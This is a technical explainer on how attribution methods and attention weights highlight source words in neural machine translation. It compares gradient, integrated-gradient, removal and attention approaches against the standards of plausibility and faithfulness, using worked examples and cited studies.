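# Judging highlighted source words as explanations of neural machine translation

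## Highlighted words and the two standards for judging them

Neural machine translation uses a neural network to read a sentence in one language and produce a translation in another, one word at a time. The network learns to do this from large collections of translated sentences, and what it learns is stored as numbers called parameters. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) examines two systems, one with about 74 million parameters and the other with about 610 million. Nobody can tell from these numbers why a system produced a particular translation, so attribution methods try to recover part of the reason. For a given word of the translation, an attribution method scores each source word for its part in producing that word, and the highest-scoring source words are highlighted. Developers want these highlights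 mostly to find out why a translation went wrong. However, there is no direct record of which words the system used, and methods that start from different assumptions can highlight different words for the same prediction.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, give an example from German–English translation. The German sentence contains *nur* ("only"). The English translation contains *should*, and no English word in it translates *nur*. One method measures how strongly the output reacts to each source word but not in which direction, and it gives *nur* a high score for *should*. A second method keeps the direction and gives *nur* a large negative score, meaning that the word made *should* less likely. So *nur* is highlighted under the first method but not the second. Ding and colleagues prefer the second, because a person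 matching up the two sentences would never pair *nur* with *should*. That reason is fair if the aim is to match what people would say, but someone trying to find out what the network reacted to may well want to know that *nur* counted strongly against *should*.

### Where a translated word can come from

Most of the systems in this literature have two parts. An encoder turns the source sentence x into a series of vectors, and a decoder writes the translation from left to right. At each step t the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability,

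P(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, x),

where y_1 … y_{t−1} is the target prefix, the part of the translation already produced. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the probability of the whole translation.

A sentence pair from Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, illustrates this. The German is *und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen*, and the English is "and we want to make this material accessible to everyone". When the decoder predicts *accessible*, it has already produced the prefix "and we want to make this material". The meaning still missing is in *verfügbar*, so a reader would expect that word to matter most. The prefix matters too, because it already contains *make*, so the decoder doesn't need to translate *machen* again. The next word is *to*. English tends to continue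 "accessible" with "to" whatever the German says, so the prefix probably accounts for much of this prediction.

Moradi and colleagues describe this as a general difference, in which function words such as *to* and *the* depend more on the target side and content words more on the source. In the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, Li (2022) reports two extremes from earlier work. A name that the system copies comes almost entirely from the source, while *gentlemen* after "ladies and" comes largely from the prefix. Many words need both. An explanation that can highlight only source words therefore cannot show that a word was chosen mainly because of the English already written.

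### Scores, maps and highlighted words

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) write every attribution method as a function φ(w; y, c), where y is the predicted word, c is the context (source sentence and prefix), and w is a word in that context. If φ is larger for w than for w′, then according to the method, w was more useful for the prediction. Some methods can score both source and prefix words, but others can score only source words in some architectures.

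The scores for a whole sentence pair form an attribution map, a table with a row for each source word and a column for each target word. Each column is best read as a separate explanation, because each target word is a separate prediction, made from a longer prefix than the one before it.

To turn a column into highlighted words, one keeps the k words with the highest scores. Suppose a method gave *verfügbar* 0.60, *machen* 0.25 and *alle* 0.10 in the column for *accessible* (the numbers are invented). With k = 1 the highlight is *verfügbar*, and with k = 2 it is *verfügbar* and *machen*. Li and colleagues take the top k words from the source and another k from the prefix, so a prediction gets up to 2k words. The highlights don't show the scores, so a column with one dominant word looks the same as a column of near ties. Drawing the map can also lose information. For their figures, Ding and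 colleagues set negative scores to zero, which is harmless if one only wants the top word but makes a word that counted against the prediction look like one that had no effect.

A further complication is that these systems mostly split text into subwords, frequent fragments that can be combined to form rarer words, so that a small vocabulary covers a large language. The German–English system of Li and colleagues had 8,876 such units on the English side. A long German word may consist of several subwords, each with its own score. Gradient-based methods produce a list of numbers for each subword, one for every dimension of the vector that represents it. Someone has to decide how to reduce all of these to one number per word.

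In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) first keep, within each word and for each dimension, the value that is largest in absolute size, with its sign. They then take the Euclidean norm over the dimensions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. This gives a table of source words by target words, but because the norm is never negative, the table cannot show that a word counted against a prediction. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tried averaging over the dimensions, but settled on the norm because it gave better results in their experiments. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that two maps made with the same attribution method can differ because the values were combined differently.

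Before any scoring, the experimenter also has to choose whose translation to explain. In free decoding, the system generates its own translation and the method explains that. In forced decoding, the experimenter supplies a translation, usually a human one, and makes the system go through it word by word. If the supplied text has *accessible* where the system would have generated *available*, *accessible* still goes into the prefix, and the method explains the probability of *accessible*.

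Forcing lets experimenters use fixed pairs of sentences in which people have marked the corresponding words. As Li points out in his tutorial, a system that translates freely will most likely produce a different translation, to which those marks do not apply. Ding and colleagues, who used both set-ups, note that forcing may require the system to predict a word to which it gives a low probability, which can make the scores noisy. Free decoding avoids this problem but leaves the experimenter without human marks, so Ding and colleagues had to build substitutes with automatic tools. Forcing also changes the question slightly, because the scores then show what in the context bears on a given word. This is not quite the same as why the system chose the word, since it may not have chosen it. Li and colleagues mostly combine the two set-ups, taking the prefix from the human translation and explaining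 the next word that the system ranks highest.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The two ways of judging *nur* are called plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. For highlighted words, plausibility means matching what people consider the reason for a translation, and faithfulness means matching what the model computed. An explanation can have either property without the other. Some papers call their version of faithfulness fidelity.

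*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) gives the sentence "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room." The Italian translation must mark the housekeeper's gender, and *he* shows that it should be masculine. In March 2025, ChatGPT nevertheless produced the feminine *la governante*. An attribution method might highlight *housekeeper* and *he* for *governante*. Anyone who knows Italian would find this sensible, because those are the two words a translator needs. But *he* should lead to a masculine form, so it cannot be what produced the feminine one. The highlight is plausible but, as far as the gender is concerned, probably unfaithful.

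Such cases are common. Manna and colleagues took pairs of English sentences that differ only in the pronoun, *he* in one and *she* in the other, and counted how often a system got the gender of the profession right in both. The three systems did so in 6.12%, 30.24% and 38.45% of pairs. In a failed pair, the pronoun may still have shifted the probabilities without changing the word, but it did not reliably decide the form, so highlighting it would make the system look better than it is.

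A highlight can also look wrong but be right. Attanasio and colleagues studied sentences in which *she* refers to a mechanic and the Spanish translation uses the masculine *mecánico*. In such misgendered translations, the pronoun tended to have low scores. A map that leaves out *she* looks like a poor explanation to a reader who expects the pronoun to matter, but it may accurately describe a system that did not use the pronoun. For somebody trying to repair the system, that map is more useful than one that looks right but is wrong. However, a low score is evidence that the system did not use the pronoun only if the scoring method is itself faithful, which was in doubt.

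Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement of explanations should play no part in testing faithfulness. They argue that people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful, since if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made correct answers, because these encode what the model ought to do, and an explanation has to work for mistakes too. Showing that explanations help their users is not enough either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the system reached its answer.

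What is left to test with? Here one has to assume something about how reasoning shows itself in behaviour, and Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on one of three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Where an explanation can itself serve as a model, it should then reproduce the original's decisions.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of such cases should then resemble each other.
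- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest. Deleting the highlighted words should then change the prediction, and deleting the others should not.

Any test that judges highlighted words by deleting them needs something like the last of these assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The assumption is somewhat doubtful for translation. In the housekeeper sentence, the pronoun affects the Italian noun only because it refers to the housekeeper, so the contributions of the two words are hardly independent.

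They also argue against treating faithfulness as pass or fail. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation and the model disagree. They think it is more productive to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which kind of input. This approach suits translation much better, since a method might do well on nouns and badly on commas.

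### Word alignments and the alignment error rate

Judging plausibility requires a record of what people think, and in translation the most convenient record is word alignment, which links source words to the target words that translate them. One word can link to several, as German *übermorgen* does to the four English words "the day after tomorrow". To compare an attribution map with human links, researchers usually count the highest-scoring source word in each column as a predicted link.

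The standard measure of disagreement is the alignment error rate, or AER, which Li gives as

AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|).

A is the set of predicted links, S the set that annotators considered sure, and P the set they considered possible, which includes every sure link. The bars give the number of links in a set, and A∩S is the set of links that A and S share. A lower AER is better. Suppose a method predicts 4 links and the annotators marked 3 sure ones. Two of the predictions are sure links, one is only possible, and one is wrong. Then |A∩S| is 2 and |A∩P| is 3, because sure links also count as possible. AER is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29, which papers usually print as 29. If the method had predicted the missing sure link instead of the wrong one, AER would have been 1 − 7/7 = 0, even though one of the four links was only possible. AER penalizes missed sure links and predicted links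 outside P, but not links that are only possible.

AER is easy to compute and uses human alignments, but it measures a rather narrow kind of plausibility. An alignment records which words translate each other, and a word can matter to a translation without being translated by it. In an example from Manna and colleagues, all three systems translated *librarian* as *la bibliotecaria* when the English sentence contained *she* and as *il bibliotecario* when it contained *he*. Nothing else in the English had changed, so the pronoun must have decided the ending. A human annotator would still link the Italian noun to *librarian* alone, so AER would count an error if a method ranked the pronoun first. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, found that a system's internal weights on the source words differ from alignments partly because they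 also cover context words that influence the translation. AER also skips target words that have no aligned source word.

Several studies also use BLEU, which scores a system's translation by how many short word sequences it shares with one or more human reference translations. Higher scores mean closer overlap. Researchers use BLEU to judge explanations only indirectly, by deleting or supplying highlighted words and measuring how much the score changes.

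## Why gradients and word removal highlight different words

Most attribution methods for translation rely on measuring how the probability of the target word responds either to a very small change in a source word or to that word's removal. If the probability were a weighted sum of the inputs, the response to a small change would predict the effect of removal exactly. In a neural network, the response can flatten out or change direction as the change gets larger, so the two experiments can highlight different words even when both are done correctly.

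### Gradient norm and gradient × input

Nobody can change *verfügbar* by one per cent. One can change its embedding, though, which is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network (256 numbers in the smaller systems of Li and colleagues). Let w be the embedding of a source word and P(y | c) the probability of the target word y in context c. The gradient is

g = ∂P(y | c) / ∂w.

It has one entry for each entry of w, which gives the rate at which the probability rises as that entry increases. Two attribution scores come straight from it:

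- Gradient norm = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|
- Gradient × input = g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_dw_d

The gradient norm sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It measures how much the probability would change if every number in the embedding moved up or down by the same tiny amount, with the directions chosen to maximize the change.

Gradient × input keeps the sign. Ding and colleagues derive it by representing a source word as a vector with a 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative of the probability with respect to the 1 is the dot product above. They ignore the zeros because a zero only means that the source word is not some other word. The score therefore describes how the probability changes when the word's whole embedding is scaled up slightly.

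The sum g₁w₁ + … + g_dw_d also estimates how much removing the word, by replacing its embedding with zeros, would lower the probability. The estimate is exact if the probability changes at a constant rate between the word's embedding and zero, and otherwise its accuracy depends on how much that rate varies.

### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

A gradient describes the network at a single point, and that point may be unrepresentative. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in small steps from one image to another that looked identical to a person. An image classifier labelled every image on the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They therefore proposed averaging over noisy copies of the input,

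M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + ε_n)],

where M is the original map and each ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually looked best, though the ideal level varied between images. For translation, Ding and colleagues add the noise to the embeddings.

The result is the average sensitivity near the input. The choice of score to average matters, because signed scores that swing between +1 and −1 cancel out, while their absolute values average to 1. The original case for SmoothGrad was also mostly about plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they looked at a sample of 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledge that a noisy map could faithfully describe a network that relies on scattered pixels. Ding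 and colleagues separately measured whether smoothing helps with word alignments.

Integrated gradients also average gradients, but along a line. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw this line from a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, to the real input x. The score for entry i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

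where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Adding the scores for all the entries of an embedding gives a score for the word, which is its contribution relative to the empty input. In practice one replaces the integral with the average gradient at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. For a translation system they needed 100 to 1,000, because the network was so nonlinear. He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, settled on 300.

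Nourbakhsh and colleagues include two methods related to this one in their comparison. GradientSHAP adds noise to the input, picks a baseline at random from a set, takes the gradient at a random point between the two, and averages over many draws. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the real input with its response to a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer.

### Removing a word

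Prediction difference needs no gradient at all. Li and colleagues define it as

P(y | c) − P(y | c without w),

and they remove w by replacing its embedding with zeros. A positive score means that the probability fell when the word disappeared. A negative score means that the word had been holding the probability down.

Value zeroing removes a word later in the computation. In an attention layer, the network builds the new vector for a position by mixing "value vectors" from other positions, each with its own weight. Value zeroing sets one of these value vectors to zero, leaves everything that determines the weights as it was, and measures how far the resulting vector turns:

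score = 1 − cos(altered vector, original vector).

This score is never negative. It is based on an internal vector rather than the probability of y, so it would be the same for any target word at that step. A vector can change direction substantially without changing which word is most probable.

The methods need very different amounts of computation. Li and colleagues point out that training needs only one gradient calculation per sentence, whereas an explanation needs one for every target word. For a 20-word source and a 20-word translation, gradient norm and gradient × input need 20 gradient calculations, SmoothGrad with 50 copies needs 1,000, and integrated gradients with 300 points need 6,000. Prediction difference needs 21 runs of the network, one ordinary run and one for each blanked source word, because a single run gives the probabilities of all the words in a fixed translation.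 It needs further runs to score the words of the prefix, whereas the same gradient calculations already cover them.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. Suppose that three source words bear on a target word, and that one number for each of them, a, b and c, describes how strongly it is present. The score of the target word is

S = min(1, a + b) − 0.3c.

In the real sentence a = b = c = 1, and in the baseline all three are 0. Either a or b alone brings the first term to its maximum of 1, so they are redundant evidence. The third word counts against the target word, as *nur* did against *should*. S is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the real sentence and 0 for the baseline.

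| Method | Question it answers | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | How sensitive is S to a small change? | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gradient × input | What is the signed contribution, judging by the slope here? | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| SmoothGrad (signed, σ = 0.5) | How sensitive is S on average nearby? | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | What is the contribution relative to an empty input? | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
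| Prediction difference | What does S lose without this one word? | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

The gradient of S is (0, 0, −0.3). Since a + b is 2, a small change in either leaves the sum well above 1 and doesn't change S. Removing a doesn't change S either, because b alone still brings the sum to 1. Removing c raises S from 0.7 to 1, so its prediction difference is −0.3.

Integrated gradients start from the empty input, where the slope in a and b is 1. Halfway along the line, a + b reaches 1 and the slope drops to 0, so a and b each get an average of 0.5. The three scores add up to 0.7, which equals S. SmoothGrad captures a little of the same slope because, with this much noise, a + b falls below 1 in about 8% of the noisy copies, and only those copies contribute. Doubling σ to 1 would raise the two scores to about 0.24, so the result depends heavily on σ, which the network does not determine.

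If only one word is highlighted, gradient norm selects c, the only word that made the target word less likely. Integrated gradients rank a and b joint first. For gradient × input and prediction difference, the highlighted word depends on how one ranks negative scores. Li and colleagues take the words with the largest values, so a and b tie at zero and c comes last. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, rank by absolute value, which puts c first.

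### Saturation and redundancy

The zeros in the table have two causes. One is saturation, where an input has already raised the output as far as it can, so the output no longer responds to small changes in that input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is responsible for the entire output. Translation systems are prone to saturation when they are confident, because a probability already close to 1 can barely increase. Ding and colleagues give saturation as one of their reasons for using SmoothGrad.

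Removal handles simple saturation well, because setting x to 0 brings the output down to 0. It handles redundancy less well. In the worked example, removing a and b together would lower S from 0.7 to −0.3, but removing one word at a time does not reveal this drop.

For example, in "The mechanic said she had lost her keys", both *she* and *her* suggest that the mechanic is a woman, so a system translating into Spanish could use either word to choose the feminine noun. Blanking *she* might then leave the translation unchanged, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the system ignores pronouns.

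In Chinese–English translation, He and colleagues ranked words by how much the translation deteriorated when they blanked each one alone. This ranking was better than integrated gradients at identifying one damaging word, but worse when they blanked two or more together. Redundancy would explain the reversal, though so would other interactions between words.

Integrated gradients don't handle interactions properly either. If two words are useful only together, with S = a × b, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so prediction difference gives (1, 1), whereas it gave the redundant pair (0, 0). Integrated gradients give (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. This is a sensible way to share the credit, but it doesn't distinguish a word whose removal would leave the score unchanged from one whose removal would reduce it to zero. Removing *she* is a direct test of whether the system can do without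 it.

### Sign, embedding dimensions and layers

Whether to keep the sign depends partly on what it means. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where the same object can produce gradients of either sign. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. In their handwritten digit data, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient was evidence for the digit. In translation, the sign of gradient × input is clearly meaningful for the word as a whole, because it shows whether more of the word would raise or lower the probability.

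Combining the scores for a word's embedding entries into one number often removes their sign. Suppose the integrated gradients for the entries of a two-number embedding are 0.4 and −0.4. Their sum is 0, so on balance the word contributed nothing relative to the baseline. Their Euclidean norm, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues use for their gradient methods, is about 0.57. With the norm, the word scores no longer add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, so integrated gradients lose their most distinctive property.

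Even two unsigned summaries of the gradient can rank words differently. A word with gradient entries (2, 2) has a larger sum of absolute values than a word with entries (3, 0), at 4 against 3, but a smaller Euclidean norm, at about 2.8 against 3.

A related problem is that the gradient norm lacks affine scale invariance, so its attributions can change with the units of the input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates this property with a model designed for Fahrenheit and then adjusted to Celsius, whose attributions should stay the same for the same temperatures. If one multiplies one embedding entry by ten for every word and adjusts the next layer to compensate, the translations stay exactly the same, but the gradient for that entry shrinks to a tenth, which can change the ranking of the words. Gradient × input is unaffected by this rescaling, because the tenfold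 entry cancels the smaller gradient.

Finally, one can compute a gradient at any layer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues mostly use the first layer, where each vector still belongs to one subword. For layer gradient × activation, which applies gradient × input at a hidden layer, they use the last encoder layer because the decoder uses that layer's vectors. By that point the encoder has mixed information between positions. In the sentence about the housekeeper and *he*, the vector at *housekeeper* may already contain the gender from the pronoun. A last-layer gradient would then highlight *housekeeper*, while a first-layer gradient could still highlight *he*. Both could be correct, but only the first-layer gradient strictly measures the influence of source words.

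### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues found that they couldn't test attribution methods satisfactorily by experiment. If the output falls when one removes the highlighted inputs, the reason may be that the altered input looks like nothing the network saw in training. They therefore began with properties that any good method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero.
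- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Dummy: a feature that the output never depends on gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same part in the network, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

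Plain gradients violate sensitivity whenever saturation makes them zero. Integrated gradients satisfy all six axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues also show that among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only the one that uses a straight line always respects symmetry.

Developers can use completeness to check whether they have used enough points on the line. With only five points, the worked example gives a and b 0.4 each, and the scores add up to 0.5 instead of 0.7, so more points are needed. But completeness guarantees only the total. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give the whole score of 1 to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which adds the inputs one at a time and averages over every order, gives half to each. Both sets of scores are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that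 preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

Implementation invariance is a substantial assumption. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy it and DeepLIFT among those that don't. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that credit for an output belongs to the inputs, however the network computes it. But two networks could compute identical outputs in different ways, and an invariant method cannot distinguish them. If a faithful explanation must reflect what the model computed internally, this axiom excludes part of what the explanation should show. The axiom fits much better with the first assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

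### The choice of baseline

None of the axioms determines the baseline. In the worked example, suppose the baseline is a = b = 0.5 and c = 0. Then a + b is 1 at the start and the slope for a and b is 0 all along the line, so integrated gradients give (0, 0, −0.3). Like the earlier scores, these satisfy completeness, because S falls from 1 at this baseline to 0.7. Changing only the baseline has reduced the scores for a and b to 0.

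For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They admit that this isn't a valid input, since no word has such an embedding, but they observe that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In their translation example, they keep the markers for the start and end of the sentence in the baseline. The formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for these markers, so they get a score of exactly zero regardless of their effect on the output. He and colleagues use a sequence of zeros as long as the source, so a marker that belongs to the source can get a nonzero score.

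They also recommend a baseline with an output near zero, which is hard to arrange in translation. Suppose the model predicts *to* after "we want to make this material accessible" with probability 0.9 when it has the German sentence, and 0.8 when the source is blanked out and the prefix is left in place (these numbers are also invented). The scores of the German words then add up to only 0.1, which is reasonable because most of the prediction did not come from the source. But Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescale every column of their maps to run from 0 to 1, so the top source word for *to* would look as influential as the top source word for *accessible*.

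Prediction difference requires a similar choice about how to represent a missing word. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish filling the gap with a fixed reference value, filling it with values drawn from a reference distribution, and averaging over the values that would normally occur given the remaining inputs. For a missing pronoun, the last option would mean averaging over the pronouns that fit the rest of the sentence. The second and third options generally agree only if the inputs are independent, and words in a sentence are not.

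### How much methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. Their measures of disagreement included feature agreement, the share of the top k inputs that two methods have in common, and rank agreement, the share that both methods also rank in the same position.

They compared six methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. The last two fit a simple model to the original model's outputs for many altered inputs. On a small table of data about criminal defendants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Judging by the formulas, this may be because only the second pair multiplies by the input. In the worked example every input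 is 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing, and the methods differ because of saturation instead.

For text, they explained a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, with k = 11, or about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The plain gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, so they shared about seven of their top eleven words. Two random selections would share nearly three, so the overlap was greater than chance, but a reader shown one list would still miss about four words from the other. The neat division into two groups did not carry over to text, where the gradient methods agreed with one another more than with LIME or KernelSHAP. These figures come from a classifier, so they are at best a rough guide to translation systems.

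*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduces the disagreement on the same defendant data and attributes it mainly to differences in how the methods measure effects, rather than in their quality. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey similarly trace many disagreements to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity a method passes back through the layers. They think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two explanations is correct. That seems right when no one has specified what the explanation is for. But if a developer asks whether the system would still produce the feminine noun without *she*, that question has a correct answer, and some methods will get it wrong.

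### What attributions cannot guarantee

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features carry overlapping information. "Complete" here means that the ranking decides every pair of features, not that the scores add up. The proof requires only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models exist which rank the features differently. Suppose someone trained a translation system twice, and the first version relied more on *she* and the second more on *her*. A ranking faithful to each version would differ between them, so it would not be stable.

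This doesn't prevent a faithful ranking for one fixed system, but it does suggest caution about treating a highlight as a fact about translation systems in general, or even about the next version of the same system. One solution is to allow ties, as integrated gradients do for a and b, but highlighting the top k words can still force a choice. With k = 1, the program would highlight only one of two equal words.

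Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to a single model. Suppose a user wants to infer from an attribution how the output behaves when one feature changes near the actual input, for example whether it rises or falls. For any method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients, and for a sufficiently flexible class of models, every test based on the attribution alone obeys

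specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity here is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly rejecting one that is absent. Random guessing does as well as these attribution methods on both measures. The proof relies on the fact that attribution scores depend on how the model behaves far from the input. Changing the model there can give the attribution any value without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

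An integrated gradient may not match the effect of a small change to the input. In the worked example, the word a has an integrated gradient of 0.5, yet slightly increasing a has no effect on S. Conversely, if an output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the way from the baseline to the input, the integrated gradient is 0 even though the output is falling steeply at the input. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, which is a good reason not to regard it as just a cruder version of integrated gradients.

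A worst-case theorem might matter little for ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing, both at telling whether to increase or decrease a feature and at telling whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments included no translation systems. The theorem also concerns features that can take many values, like the entries of an embedding, whereas a developer usually cares whether a whole word is present.

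They advise defining the question first and then querying the model directly, as many times as necessary. If the question is what effect losing one word has, this means computing the prediction difference. When words are redundant, this takes more queries because the words have to be removed in combination. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, which is manageable, but more than a million possible subsets.

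## What attention weights show and what they leave out

The network computes attention weights whenever it predicts a word, so obtaining them takes no extra runs, whereas removing words in many combinations takes many. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, which makes them look like percentages of importance.

### Cross-attention step by step

The encoder supplies one vector for each source position, h₁ to h_m. Before each prediction, the decoder mixes these vectors into a single context vector, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. In the system that Moradi and colleagues tested in 2019, the decoder is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the translation from one step to the next. Each step goes as follows:

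1. The decoder updates its summary s_t, using the previous target word, the previous summary and the previous context vector.
2. It compares s_t with every source vector and gives each position a score, e_i = s_t · (W h_i), where W is a table of learned numbers.
3. It turns the scores into weights, α_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_m)).
4. It forms the context vector c_t = α₁h₁ + … + α_m h_m, and computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary from s_t and c_t.

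If we ignore the other source words, and *verfügbar*, *machen* and *alle* have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of the mixture comes from the position of *verfügbar*, so that word is highlighted.

The Transformer, the architecture behind most later systems, does this several times for each target word. Each layer has several "heads", and each head derives two vectors from every source position: a key, which determines the weight, and a value, which goes into the mixture. The Transformer that Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) analyse in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* has six layers of four heads, which gives 24 sets of cross-attention weights for every target word. To highlight source words, someone has to pick a layer and combine its heads, usually by averaging.

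People first read attention weights as alignments because earlier statistical systems had provided word alignments. Those systems built a translation from phrases, each produced from one particular source phrase. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that the resulting word alignment can serve as an explanation, since it records where each phrase came from. Neural systems had no such record, so when Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in 2014, the table of weights looked like a replacement. *Confidence through Attention* (2017) describes these soft alignments as a useful by-product and proposes using them to judge translations, assuming that a translation is probably bad when words lack a clear alignment.

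The analogy with phrase-based systems is limited. In those systems, the linked source phrase restricted the possible translations, although a model of the target language also influenced the choice among them. A neural decoder can choose any word in its vocabulary, and it may rely mainly on s_t, which summarizes the prefix. The attention weights divide the source's contribution among its words but don't show how large that contribution is.

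### The same weights for every candidate word

The first three stages do not depend on the word that the decoder eventually chooses. If *accessible* has a probability of 0.6 and *available* 0.3, both have the same attention weights, as does every other word in the vocabulary. The weights therefore cannot explain why the system preferred *accessible* to *available*. Gradient × input and prediction difference start from the probability of a particular word, so they can give the source words different scores for *accessible* than for *available*.

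In forced decoding, AER can count a sensible highlight as an error. In an example from Ferrando and Costa-jussà, the German speech opens with *Herr Kommissar*. The human translation starts with *Commissioner*, but the system ranks *Mr* highest. If the largest weight falls on *Herr*, AER counts an error for *Commissioner*, although *Herr* would be a sensible highlight for *Mr*.

### Weights compared with alignments

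In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles checked how often the source word with the largest weight was the one that an automatic alignment program, fast-align, linked to the target word. The two matched for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five of the six translation directions, but for only 14.9% in German–English. In the sentence they show, every link appears to be off by one position. Translations between German and English were good in both directions, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch. They had also seen divergence this large with other training data. Fast-align's own mistakes rule out a perfect score, but they hardly account for 14.9%.

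Part of the reason may be that each source vector contains information about the entire sentence, because, as Koehn and Knowles note, the recurrent encoder reads the sentence in both directions. If the vector next to *verfügbar* carries enough of that word's meaning, the decoder can use that vector instead. The highlight would then correctly show which position the decoder used, but the word at that position would not be the one being translated.

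Transformer encoders mix words too, though researchers disagree about how strongly. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of each new vector comes from other positions rather than its own, and found that the share was well below half in masked language models, which fill in missing words. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that what a position keeps from the layer below already contains whatever earlier layers mixed in. Small shares do add up across layers. In a rough calculation with invented numbers, replacing 20% of a vector at each of six layers would leave only about 26% of the original. Neither study measured translation encoders.

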